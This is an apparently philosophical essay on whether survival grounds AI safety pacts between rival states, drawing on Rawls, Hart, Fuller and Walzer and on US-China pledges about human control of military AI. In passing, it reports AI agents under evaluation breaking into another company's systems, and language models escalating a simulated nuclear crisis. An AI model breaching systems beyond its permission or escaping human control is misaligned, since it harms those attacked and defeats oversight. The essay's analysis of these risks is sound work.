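# Survival as the shared moral basis of AI safety pacts between rival states

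## What a survival pact is, and three questions about it

Governments that reject each other's political systems sometimes agree to restrict the same technology. On 19 November 2026, US president Donald Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes this account to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Bessent described the agreement in two ways that do not quite match: that humans should be involved in "any" military decision an AI makes, and that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

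The rivalry continued. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Two months earlier, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Washington had accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and Beijing had accused Washington of wanting a "monopoly of the AI industry". The two governments also disagree on how a country should choose its rulers. Americans can remove theirs through free and competitive elections, but people in China, an authoritarian state, cannot.

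A survival pact is an agreement between states whose stated or evident purpose is to avoid a catastrophe that would harm them all. The Shenzhen understanding is a borderline case because its purpose is evident enough but its terms are not. The idea is older than AI. In an interview with China Daily (2026), the commentator Teng recalled that Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risk while they competed fiercely, and argued that the same logic applies now. Few people doubt that rivals can share a wish to avoid disaster, but philosophers and diplomats can reasonably dispute how much moral weight that wish will carry.

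### What the catastrophe would be

One of the dangers is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts that draws on evidence from before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. That judgment became less certain in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly had set up, examined the breach. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. People halted the incident,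 so it was not loss of control in the full sense, and the panel did not predict a severe case. But the panel's earlier *Preliminary Report* (2026) had warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

AI could also help people build weapons of mass destruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back.

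The remaining danger is escalation, in which AI speeds up or worsens a crisis between armed states. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, though full strategic nuclear attack was rare. No government is known to let a chatbot run a crisis, so the result is evidence of how the models tend to reason, but little evidence of how likely a war is. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* describes a more ordinary route to escalation, in which armed forces that use AI have less time for decisions and a system may set off a conflict that nobody intended.

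A survival pact needs a disaster that every party would count as a disaster for itself, so not every grave AI risk belongs on this list. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat no member would choose and none could contain alone. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* also names the concentration of power alongside misuse and loss of control. Concentration of power is a different sort of problem, because a state that expects to hold that power may want it.

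### Three questions with separate answers

Of any such pact one can ask:

- Does it express a value that the parties share?
- Does it bind a party when breaking it would pay?
- Does it make anything legitimate?

These three questions can have different answers. Rivals who both want to survive may not share a morality, and even a shared morality may not bind them or give their arrangements authority. An invented case shows how.

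Suppose that Arvia, a democracy, and Belmark, a one-party state, agree that neither will train an AI system above a certain size. They create an inspectorate with the right to enter large data centres, including those in neighbouring countries that had no part in the talks. Arvia's ministers would regard the death of any population as terrible, while Belmark's leaders care only about Belmark and would not regret the deaths of Arvia's people. Both governments want the pact, but Belmark does not share the value that Arvia sees in it.

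The pact may still be binding. Arvia gave its word, Belmark gave something up in reliance on it, and many people think a promise creates an obligation whatever the other side's motives were. Traders who care nothing for each other, for example, regularly make binding contracts.

Conversely, suppose both governments sincerely care about humanity's survival, but Arvia comes to believe that humanity will be safer if Arvia builds the forbidden system before a less careful country does. Arvia's commitment to survival then gives it a reason to break the pact. Whether that reason is good enough depends on whether Arvia is right and how much its promise should count, so the shared value alone does not settle whether Arvia should keep the pact.

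Even if the parties share the value and the pact binds them, the neighbours can still ask what right the inspectors have to enter, and Belmark's citizens can ask what right their government has to rule them. Showing that the pact keeps everyone alive doesn't answer either question.

### Prudential and moral reasons

Much of the disagreement about survival pacts concerns the difference between prudential and moral reasons. A prudential reason rests on the agent's own interests. A moral reason, in the sense that matters for pacts, rests on what the agent owes to others or on the worth of their lives, and it does not lapse merely because the agent's interests change. Both often support the same act, so an agent's conduct in easy times shows little about its motive.

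Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Arvia and Belmark would each lose 100 units in a catastrophe, that training the forbidden system in secret would raise the probability of one by five percentage points, and that the resulting advantage is worth 8 units to Arvia. Arvia's expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Since 5 is less than 8, breaking the pact is in Arvia's interest. Belmark's expected loss is another 5, so a minister who gives both peoples equal weight will compare 10 with 8 and stay in. (Morality need not be a matter of adding up losses, since the promise may count as well. The sum shows only that prudence leaves out the other side's losses.) So a danger that threatens both sides is not enough to make restraint prudent for each of them, because each bears only its own part of the loss and keeps the whole gain.

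Public arguments for cooperation rely heavily on prudence. Teng told China Daily that cooperation "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection". On the American side, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written by members of a research institute who had travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control, argues that engaging China on shared risks serves American interests. But Teng also said that human beings must remain responsible for life-and-death decisions, which sounds like a moral principle, since a government could hold it even if machines made such decisions more accurately. A speaker can give both kinds of reason in the same interview, and a pact's wording will seldom show which one persuaded the parties.

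The word "shared" is also ambiguous. When two drivers meet on a narrow bridge, each wants to survive, but neither necessarily cares whether the other does. Thin survival morality is the view that states have more in common than these drivers, because states with otherwise opposed values agree on a commitment to human survival as a moral minimum. Bengio came close to this view when he told the Security Council that hopes and concerns are the same in every nation. His examples were a mother in Shanghai who worries about her sons and a father in Chicago who worries about his daughters. Taken strictly, these parents are like the drivers, since each is worried about different children. They share a value only if each would also think it wrong to save their own children by sacrificing the other's. Most parents probably would, but it is less clear that their governments would.

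There is decent evidence of shared concern, at least among specialists. A contributor to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, has observed that many experts on both sides have similar worries regardless of political differences. In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. That may well be enough to start talks, though it falls well short of agreeing on a value.

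### Legitimacy, and what might have it

Legitimacy is the right to make rules and seek compliance with them. An occupying army may have the power to make rules, and may be obeyed, without having that right. A claim that a survival pact "has legitimacy" can be about the pact itself, which is a rule, the rule-making body it often sets up, or the governments behind it.

If the claim is about the agreement, it matters whether the parties had the standing to set this rule, whether one of them signed under threat, and whether they have imposed duties on people who had no say. Arvia and Belmark may limit their own laboratories, but they would need a further argument to justify banning everyone else's.

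The question may instead be about a body that the agreement creates, such as an inspectorate. The inspectorate keeps making decisions after the signing, many of which its founders did not foresee, so a fair treaty can produce an unaccountable agency. Anyone who defends the agency has to explain why these officials, with these procedures, may tell others what to do.

The claim may instead be about a signing government's right to rule its population, which seems to have little to do with whether it signs a safety agreement. People often call for a pact with a government while denying that it has this right. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China, which he called "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". He wanted China's cooperation but was not endorsing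 its form of government. A government's right to rule also does not make its agreements just, since two fairly elected governments can sign an agreement that wrongs a third country.

### Rawls's test: what happens when power shifts

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi. This distinction, which he kept in *Political Liberalism* (1993), sharpens the questions about value and binding force. A modus vivendi is an arrangement that each party keeps because doing so suits it, given the current balance of power and interests. Rawls's example is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims and interests. Prudent negotiators, he wrote, will look for an equilibrium point, where it is public knowledge that neither state would gain by a violation. Each state then complies out of national interest,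 including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties, but remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

Inspections can bring Arvia to such a point. Suppose that inspectors would catch a secret training run half the time, and that Arvia would lose 8 in trade and reputation if caught. The expected loss from a breach rises from 5 to 5 + 4 = 9, while the gain is still 8, so Arvia stays in the pact. Its attitude to Belmark has not changed. If a technical breakthrough then raises the gain to 12, Arvia leaves.

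Some current proposals aim only at this. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. On this view, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

An overlapping consensus is an agreement on principles that each party affirms for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook, which can differ from party to party. In Rawls's model case, one group supports a political conception of justice because its religious faith leads to toleration, another because it holds a liberal moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and a third because it finds the political values sufficient in themselves. The conception is itself a moral one, and all three groups support it for moral reasons.

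Rawls told the two apart by asking whether a party would still comply if power shifted in its favour. His example of failure was the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century. Both faiths held that a ruler must uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so where they accepted toleration they did so as a modus vivendi, and whichever became dominant would have dropped it. For the Shenzhen understanding, the test is whether a government would still make its automated forces wait for a human decision if they became faster and more reliable than its rival's. Bessent told CNBC that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. That amounts to a forecast that both sides would pass the test, and there is no evidence yet to check it against.

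The test can show that a state's commitment was conditional, if the state leaves when it grows stronger, but it can't show that a commitment was moral, because a state that stays may still be afraid. Being stronger than a rival doesn't protect a state from a system that nobody can stop, so a purely self-interested pact against loss of control might outlast the typical treaty Rawls had in mind, unless the stronger side convinces itself that its lead allows it to build such a system safely. A pact about automated weapons lacks this advantage, because the stronger side may expect to win.

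Rawls also drew his contrast within his political liberalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains is an account of the legitimate use of political power in a democracy. He left relations between states as a possible later extension of his principles. He thought an overlapping consensus possible because citizens of a constitutional democracy inherit centuries of democratic thought and practice. The United States and China have no such common inheritance. Some scholars also doubt that self-interest is as poor a foundation as Rawls supposed. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, a critique of his account of prudential reasoning, argues that such reasoning can itself motivate self-restraint and some regard for others. If so, a modus vivendi between rivals could become more stable than its origins in self-interest suggest.

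John Rawls reads Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, as addressing a country where people's only common ground for political argument was the fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life. The American political theorist Michael Walzer thinks that people with very different moral outlooks still recognise a few of the same norms. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the aim of survival explains why every society needs certain basic rules.

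## The vow that a nuclear war must never be fought: Hart on survival

The best-known statement that rival states have agreed on about their survival is that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan, the US president, declared this in April 1982. Wittner recounts in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that US officials were then touring Western Europe to promote American nuclear policy, including new cruise and Pershing missiles, and were pleased with how the language was received. Reagan may well have meant what he said, too.

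Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, adopted the sentence when they met in Geneva in November 1985. In their joint statement, which the Reagan Library (1985) reproduces, they acknowledged the differences between their systems and agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought. They also stressed the importance of preventing any war between them, "whether nuclear or conventional", and promised not to seek military superiority.

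These commitments were slight. The statement that a nuclear war must never be fought expressed a shared judgement, but neither leader promised any specific action to prevent one. Their undertaking not to seek superiority did concern conduct, but they didn't say how superiority would be measured or compliance checked. They left numerical limits to later talks. They endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", and expected their negotiators to agree on verification along the way. The first treaty from this process, on intermediate-range missiles, followed in 1987.

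Each leader also used the result for his own purposes. According to the National Security Archive (2005), an American institute that publishes declassified documents, Gorbachev went home and stressed the vow that a nuclear war must never be fought, while playing down the quarrel over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had kept the shield.

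Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in June 2021 that a nuclear war must never be fought, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement of the same principle. These five states are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the only nuclear powers recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn, two veterans of American nuclear policy, welcomed the statement as the first time all five had affirmed the principle together (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, 2022). Russia initiated it, according to the PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022). Seven weeks after the statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin had put his nuclear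 forces on heightened alert.

The five leaders had committed themselves to little more than a shared view. *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022), as printed in Beijing Review, opens with avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states and reducing strategic risks. The British government published the text as a "policy paper", *Joint Statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022). It sets no limits on weapons and provides for no inspections. Moniz and Nunn added that leaders now had to instruct their governments.

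The invasion of Ukraine did not contradict the vow either. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and the invasion was conventional. A government can fear nuclear war and still start a conventional one, and it may even rely on its rivals' fear of nuclear war to keep them from intervening. So the war is good evidence that the vow covers little, but not that it was insincere. The vow has still kept its appeal, and it reappeared in the 2026 Declaration toward Peace.

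### Hart's argument from survival

The sentence goes from a claim of fact, that a nuclear war cannot be won, to a rule, that it must never be fought. The rule follows only for parties who want to survive, an aim so obvious that the two leaders did not state it. Hart argued from survival to rules in the same way in chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* (1961), though his subject was the law and morality of a whole society.

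In the natural law tradition, Aristotle and Aquinas held that human beings have a proper end, which for Aristotle included the cultivation of the intellect and for Aquinas the knowledge of God. Hart thought that people could challenge those ends, and often had. Like Hobbes and Hume before him, he kept only the aim of survival. He based it on the fact, which could have been otherwise, that most people wish to go on living most of the time, and did not claim that nature had set survival as a goal.

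The wish to survive differs from other preferences because so much of ordinary language depends on it. Without it, words such as danger, safety, harm, disease and cure would lose their point. Hart also started from survival because anyone who asks how people should live together has already assumed that they mean to live. He wrote that his concern was with arrangements for continued existence, not "with those of a suicide club".

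This remark limits Hart's argument to people who aim to survive. Members of a suicide club could follow his reasoning and still have no reason to adopt his rules. Cliteur (1999), in *Fuller's Faith*, therefore calls the result "hypothetical natural law", meaning that if people aim to survive, they need these rules.

Hart got from the aim of survival to the rules by adding five facts he called truisms. One is that humans are vulnerable: people can kill and injure each other, and sometimes want to, so any society needs rules that restrict violence. Without such rules, Hart asked, what point would there be in beings like us having any others? In a 1958 article, which Maestri quotes in *Survival and the Law* (2019), Hart imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who drew their food from the air. They would not have the same need for rules against violence or rules about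 property.

Approximate equality means that nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone therefore has reason to fear the others and would gain from a compromise in which all hold back. Hart regarded that compromise as the basis of both legal and moral obligation.

He also pointed to limited altruism. People need rules of restraint, unlike angels, and can keep them, unlike devils willing to destroy others whatever the harm to themselves. Limited resources make some form of property necessary, since nobody can raise a crop on land that anyone may trample or harvest. Once people divide their labour, they also need a practice of promising, so that one person can rely today on what another will do next month.

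Hart's remaining fact is that people have limited understanding and strength of will. Most can see that mutual restraint serves them, but all are sometimes tempted to take its benefits without accepting its burdens. A society therefore needs sanctions. Hart saw these more as a guarantee to willing citizens that cheats would not ruin them than as the normal motive for obedience. He concluded that reason demands "voluntary co-operation in a coercive system".

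Hart called the rules that protect persons, property and promises the minimum content of natural law. Sanctions have the same standing within a state. These rules and sanctions are necessary only as long as human beings and their world stay roughly as they are.

### Which of the facts hold between states

Hart's argument applies to a pact between states only so far as his five facts have counterparts among states. Vulnerability plainly has one among nuclear powers, and the phrase "cannot be won" expresses it. Reagan's missile shield was an attempt to escape that vulnerability, and Hart's argument helps to explain why Gorbachev objected. A working shield would have removed much of the American reason for restraint while leaving the Soviet Union as exposed as before.

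Loss of control over AI fits Hart's account less neatly because his rule against violence protects people from one another, while here the danger to both states comes from a system that neither directs. The matching rule seems closer to a ban on lighting fires in a shared building than to a ban on assault. Parties who want to survive still have reason to adopt it.

Hart's points about limited altruism, limited resources and limited strength of will apply fairly easily to states. Governments care more for their own populations than for foreign ones, and they compete for land, energy and computer chips. They also give in to short-term temptation, perhaps more readily than individuals do, because leaders have often left office by the time their decisions cause harm.

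Hart himself thought that one of these facts, approximate equality, had not held among states. He wrote that states had differed so vastly in strength that organised sanctions were impossible and law covered only matters that did not touch "vital" issues. Wherever strength is very unequal, he expected the weak to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, and several strong powers, each with its dependants, to live in an uneasy peace that sometimes breaks down.

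Hart left open how far atomic weapons, "when available to all", would redress the balance. Sixty-five years later there is a partial answer. Only nine states have the weapons, and among those nine they have produced something like the equality Hart had in mind, because trying to subdue another nuclear power risks the attacker's own destruction. Hart also wondered whether the weapons would lead to forms of control more like domestic criminal law. There the effect has been nearly the reverse, because the arsenals that deter attack also make it dangerous to punish a state that has them. Ukraine's supporters sent it weapons and cut their trade with Russia, but they did not send their own armies against a state that could answer with nuclear weapons.

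Hart wrote nothing about AI, but his account suggests that whether an unequal AI race restores or removes equality depends on whether the weaker side can still do the stronger one serious harm. Suppose that Arvia and Belmark, the two invented states, would each lose 100 units in a nuclear war, while Arvia could gain 8 by attacking. Arvia does not attack. Now suppose that Arvia's AI learns to find and disable nearly all of Belmark's missiles, so that Arvia would lose only 5 in a war while Belmark would still lose 100. Both governments want to survive as much as before, but only Belmark still has a prudential reason for restraint. Hart imagined giants who lived among pygmies and needed little rest, and a state whose defences run on software comes close to that.

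Arvia may never gain this kind of lead. Belmark can hide submarines, disperse its forces or copy the technology, and a lead of a few months matters only if Arvia can do something decisive in that time.

The race could also make rival states more equal in their power to harm each other. Suppose that a careless developer anywhere could lose control of a system that then harms everyone. Belmark, though weaker in every other respect, could then endanger Arvia just by building such a system badly, so Arvia would need Belmark's restraint as much as Belmark needs Arvia's. Hart thought atomic weapons might have roughly this levelling effect. As with those weapons, the effect is limited to states that can build the technology. A country without the chips or the engineers is as exposed as any other but has no restraint to offer in exchange.

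Hart thought that a pact between states could bind them without organised sanctions. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, sets out the reasoning of Hart's next chapter. Violence between states is public, may draw in third states and has unpredictable results, so states have strong reasons to avoid it even when nobody is ready to punish them, and sanctions would add little. Hart also denied that having an obligation is the same as being likely to suffer for breaking it. Jeremy Waldron (2013), in *International Law*, counts Hart's treatment of sanctions among the insights of a chapter he otherwise finds frustrating, mainly because Hart likened international law to "primitive" law. Payandeh similarly objects that Hart compared international law with private and criminal law, when constitutional law, which also has to bind governments, might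 have been a better match.

The point about publicity is less reassuring for AI. Everyone notices an invasion, but a forbidden training run may look from the outside much like any other work in a data centre. The natural deterrent that Hart thought could partly replace sanctions is therefore weakest against the violations an AI pact would need it to prevent.

### Two limits that Hart stated himself

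Two of Hart's own observations count against treating his minimum content of natural law as evidence of a moral consensus. The argument for a consensus is that every lasting society restricts killing, so every society shares at least that much morality, and a pact against mass death only puts it in writing.

Hart observed that a society can last while denying these protections to many of its members. His examples include slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. Members of a dominant group may be scrupulous towards each other yet regard killing a slave as a waste of resources or a wrong to the slave's owner. He cites a scene in *Huckleberry Finn* where a woman learns that a steamboat accident has killed a black man and is relieved that nobody was hurt. A system of rules needs enough willing supporters to coerce everyone else, and Hart described the people it subjugates as "its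 victims, not its beneficiaries".

The same can happen between states. The nuclear powers could keep their promises to one another for a century while each did as it liked to countries without nuclear weapons. Each would have rules against killing at home, but those rules would protect different people. Hart noted that all modern states pay at least lip service to the principle that everyone is owed these basic protections. This helps, because critics can hold a government to what it professes, but it falls short of a shared conviction.

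For the same reason, the minimum content cannot supply legitimacy. A legal order that keeps its favoured members alive may be viable, but its victims may have no reason to recognise its right to rule them. Hart thought that once a society has legislators, courts and organised sanctions, there is a standing risk that the people in charge will oppress those whose support they no longer need. In *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals* (2008), Leslie Green extends the point to law in general, which he holds is by its nature morally fallible and morally risky. An AI inspectorate would carry the same risk if Arvia and Belmark could enforce their limits on smaller countries without those countries' help.

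Hart also observes that people who accept a system of rules voluntarily need not think it morally binding. They may accept it out of long-term interest, concern for others, tradition or simply because everyone else does. Some may examine their consciences, decide that they ought not to accept the system, and still accept it. It is hard to tell these people apart from the outside because law and morality share the words "ought", "must" and "obligation", and someone who uses them about a legal rule is not necessarily making a moral judgement.

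The "must" in "must never be fought" has the same ambiguity. Reagan may have meant it morally and Gorbachev prudentially, or the other way round, and the wording would be the same. According to Payandeh, Hart similarly thought that states may keep their obligations under international law out of moral conviction, but that the obligations do not depend on it. The motive still affects how long the rules are likely to last. Hart thought a system was most stable when the people who accept it also feel morally bound, which is close to Rawls's reason for preferring an overlapping consensus to a modus vivendi.

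The vow is evidence of a shared morality only if the leaders meant to protect the same people and had reasons beyond their own countries' safety. The joint statements of 1985 and 2022 are weak evidence for either condition.

### Whether survival is more than an aim

Maestri, a legal philosopher at the University of Ferrara, thinks Hart's starting point has more moral content than Hart allowed. He is writing about bioethics and wants to show that every living human being has full moral status. On his view, survival matters in itself as well as for what people do with their lives. The wish to live is both a biological fact and a norm that requires each person to respect the survival of all the others. He counts the continuation of the species as part of the value of survival.

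If he is right, nobody can recognise the value of survival and then deny its protection to slaves or foreigners. He would also have closed the gap Hart leaves between a person's wish to go on living and a wish for humanity to continue. Thin survival morality needs something like the second wish.

The fact that Arvia's citizens want to live does not imply that they must respect the same wish in Belmark's. Maestri gets from the first claim to the second largely by denying that there is any gap between facts and values. He also relies on Hart's remarks about language, but these don't help much. A general who orders a strike in order to harm the enemy still uses the word "harm" correctly. Many people believe that every human life has worth in itself, and they may be right, but they cannot derive that belief from Hart's argument.

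Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who debated with Hart for years, partly supports thin survival morality. In *The Morality of Law* (Fuller, 1964), he argued that people can agree on what is bad without first agreeing on what is perfectly good. He wrote that the commandment against killing "implies no picture of the perfect life" and rests on the plain truth that people who kill one another off cannot realise any higher ideal. By the same reasoning, Reagan and Gorbachev could agree that a nuclear war would be terrible without settling any of their disagreement over capitalism and communism.

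Fuller nevertheless thought that Hart had picked the wrong foundation. Hart had written that the overwhelming majority of people wish to live even at the cost of hideous misery, and Fuller doubted it. He borrowed a remark from Aquinas: if a captain's highest duty were to preserve the ship, the captain would keep it in port forever. Fuller's own candidate for the central principle of natural law was communication. People should open up, and keep open, the channels through which they tell each other what they perceive, feel and want. Human beings had survived so far because they could communicate, he argued, and communicating was also a large part of what made their lives human. (Cliteur thinks that the two men were closer than their quarrel suggests, since both presumed that people wish to survive. Hart asked what a society needs in order to last, and Fuller asked what a legal system needs.)

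The record of the Geneva summit gives Fuller some support. Much of the 1985 statement concerns contact, including regular meetings between ministers, a study of centres to reduce nuclear risk, exchanges of professors, language teaching, and new consulates in New York and Kiev. The National Security Archive considers the summit significant mainly for what the participants learned from it. It is hard to say how much the later arms treaties owed to the vow and how much to the talking. In 2022 there was not much talk to sustain the vow, and Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow once Russia invaded Ukraine.

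Still, communication cannot replace survival as the basis of a pact. People must be alive to communicate, as Fuller's point about killing implies, and governments also use open channels to bluff and stall. Nor does talking settle whose lives count. But unlike the vow's wording alone, regular talks can give each government some evidence of what the other means by "must".

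## The pledges to keep AI under human control: Walzer on thin norms

American and Chinese leaders have twice in two years talked about keeping AI under human control, and "control" is as open to interpretation as the "must" of the nuclear vow. The earlier and clearer pledge came when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies. The White House said that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the two governments had never agreed on this before, and China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. A month earlier, Biden's administration had already forbidden its agencies to use AI to take people out of nuclear decisions, so the pledge changed little for the American side.

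The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that honours it may still let software watch for incoming missiles, sort the evidence and draw up the options. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. If he had believed the warning and his leaders had launched in response, people would still have controlled the decision as the pledge requires.

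### What each government has said about Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026 is wider and vaguer. Bessent wavered between "any" and "major" military decisions, and the Chinese government has not described the same agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's summary of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He did not mention armed forces. Xinhua presented the words on AI as Xi's alone, and separately reported that "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for their relationship.

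The two governments do not seem to have issued a joint text on human control. The Declaration toward Peace, which they made with Russia on the same day, is a separate document. The evidence for an agreement is mostly what Bessent told CNBC the next day, when he listed it among the trip's main achievements. Trump was less specific. He told NBC that both leaders favoured some minimum of safeguards but had not discussed what it would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

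American descriptions of what Xi accepts call for some caution. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) records that before the leaders met in Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Yet The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at that day's summit. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Xinhua was still calling it artificial intelligence in November. None of this shows that Bessent misreported the talks, and a news agency may just be slow to adopt a new term. Still, it is hard to hold a government to a pledge that only its rival has described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami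 in mid-December, and could put something in writing there.

Trump also opposed AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit, though reports differ on what kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him, from White House pool reports, telling the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation in the same speech, and the headline of Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) fits that version better.

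The choice of word matters because a president who objects to every robust rule has little to offer in a safety pact, while one who objects only to global rules could still make a deal with a single rival. On either version, Trump could order the armed forces to keep people involved in military decisions without regulating any company, so the speech does not contradict Bessent. It suggests he would not accept limits on American AI laboratories, though Xi's broader wording could easily cover those laboratories.

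Bessent's and Xi's phrases also describe different things, so a weapon could satisfy either one without satisfying the other. Someone who signs whatever the software recommends is involved in the decision but doesn't control it. People can also control a system without taking part in its decisions, if they set its limits beforehand and can switch it off.

### The marchers in Prague

Walzer's theory helps show when people who use similar words share a norm. *Thick and Thin* (1994) begins with television pictures of people marching against the communist government in Prague in late 1989. Some carried signs with only the word "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer knew little about their culture and had never lived through anything similar, yet he understood the signs immediately and felt he could have marched with them.

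The marchers wanted their leaders to stop lying to them, the police to stop making arbitrary arrests, and party officials to lose their privileges. Almost anyone could understand and support those demands. The marchers were not out for any philosopher's account of truth or equality, and Walzer did not conclude that he and they held the same theory of justice. An argument about how to run the country's hospitals would have depended much more on Czech history and expectations, and an outsider would have had less to add.

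Walzer uses "thick morality" for the full moral outlook of a particular society, with its history and internal arguments, and "thin morality" for the few norms that nearly all such outlooks contain. He expected these norms to be mostly prohibitions, and his examples are "rules against murder, deceit, torture, oppression, and tyranny". He thought people hold them with particular intensity, so "thin" does not mean weak. He thought compromise and disagreement come in with the thicker parts of morality.

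Walzer thought that people learn a thick morality from the start and notice the thin part only when a crisis or a meeting with outsiders makes them see what they have in common. The thin norms are features that recur across separate moralities, rather than a foundation on which societies built them.

Walzer had worked out the idea behind this in "Nation and Universe", his 1989 Oxford lectures. He distinguished two kinds of universalism and found both in the Hebrew Bible. "Covering-law" universalism holds that there is one God and therefore one law, which one people may possess first but everyone should eventually accept. "Reiterative" universalism, or universalism by repetition, appears in the book of Amos, where God brings Israel out of Egypt, the Philistines from Caphtor and the Syrians from Kir. Each people has its own liberation, and nothing in the passage implies that the three were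 alike or led to the same laws. Walzer preferred this kind, partly because people who believe they possess the one true law are often tempted to impose it.

Someone taking the covering-law approach to AI would start with the correct definition of human control and judge both governments by it. Someone taking the reiterative approach would look for the norm in each society's own morality and then see how similar the versions are. A joint communiqué would be poor evidence that they are similar, since diplomats can agree on wording that means little in either society.

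Older sources are better evidence. In the fourth century BCE, a king blamed bad harvests when his people starved. The Confucian philosopher Mencius asked him how this differed from stabbing a man to death and blaming the weapon. European law independently came to treat a weapon as an instrument and the person who uses it as responsible for the death. If both traditions hold that people must answer for a killing and may not blame the tool, this is the kind of repetition Walzer had in mind. One ancient passage is slight evidence of what Chinese officials or officers believe today, but it makes a shared norm more plausible than the communiqués do.

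But the norm in that passage is about responsibility, and it can conflict with survival if machines make fewer fatal mistakes than officers do. So the pledges on human control might have a shared moral basis without supporting a thin morality based on survival.

### One attack under three readings

Suppose Arvia and Belmark, the invented democracy and one-party state, promise each other that "military AI will remain under human control". During a crisis in the strait between them, a Belmark system picks out 60 targets among Arvia's drones and patrol boats. A Belmark officer approves all 60 in 20 minutes, or one every 20 seconds. A proper check takes two minutes, so he had time for only ten. One of the boats turns out to have been carrying civilians.

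Belmark's leaders say they kept the promise. In a party-led state, control mainly means that the armed forces obey the party. Mao Zedong said in 1938 that the party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the party, and China's armed forces still answer to a commission that the Communist Party controls. A government with this outlook has reason to ask whether its leaders approved the system, set its limits and could have stopped it. Belmark's leaders meet all three conditions, so on this reading they would have kept the promise even if no officer had looked at the targets.

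The same outlook makes Belmark strict about other things. It would consider it a serious breach if a system ignored an order to stop or an officer used a system without permission. It might also accuse Arvia of a breach, because Arvia's forces depend on a private company's model. If the company can alter or withdraw the model, Belmark may well doubt that Arvia's government controls its own weapons.

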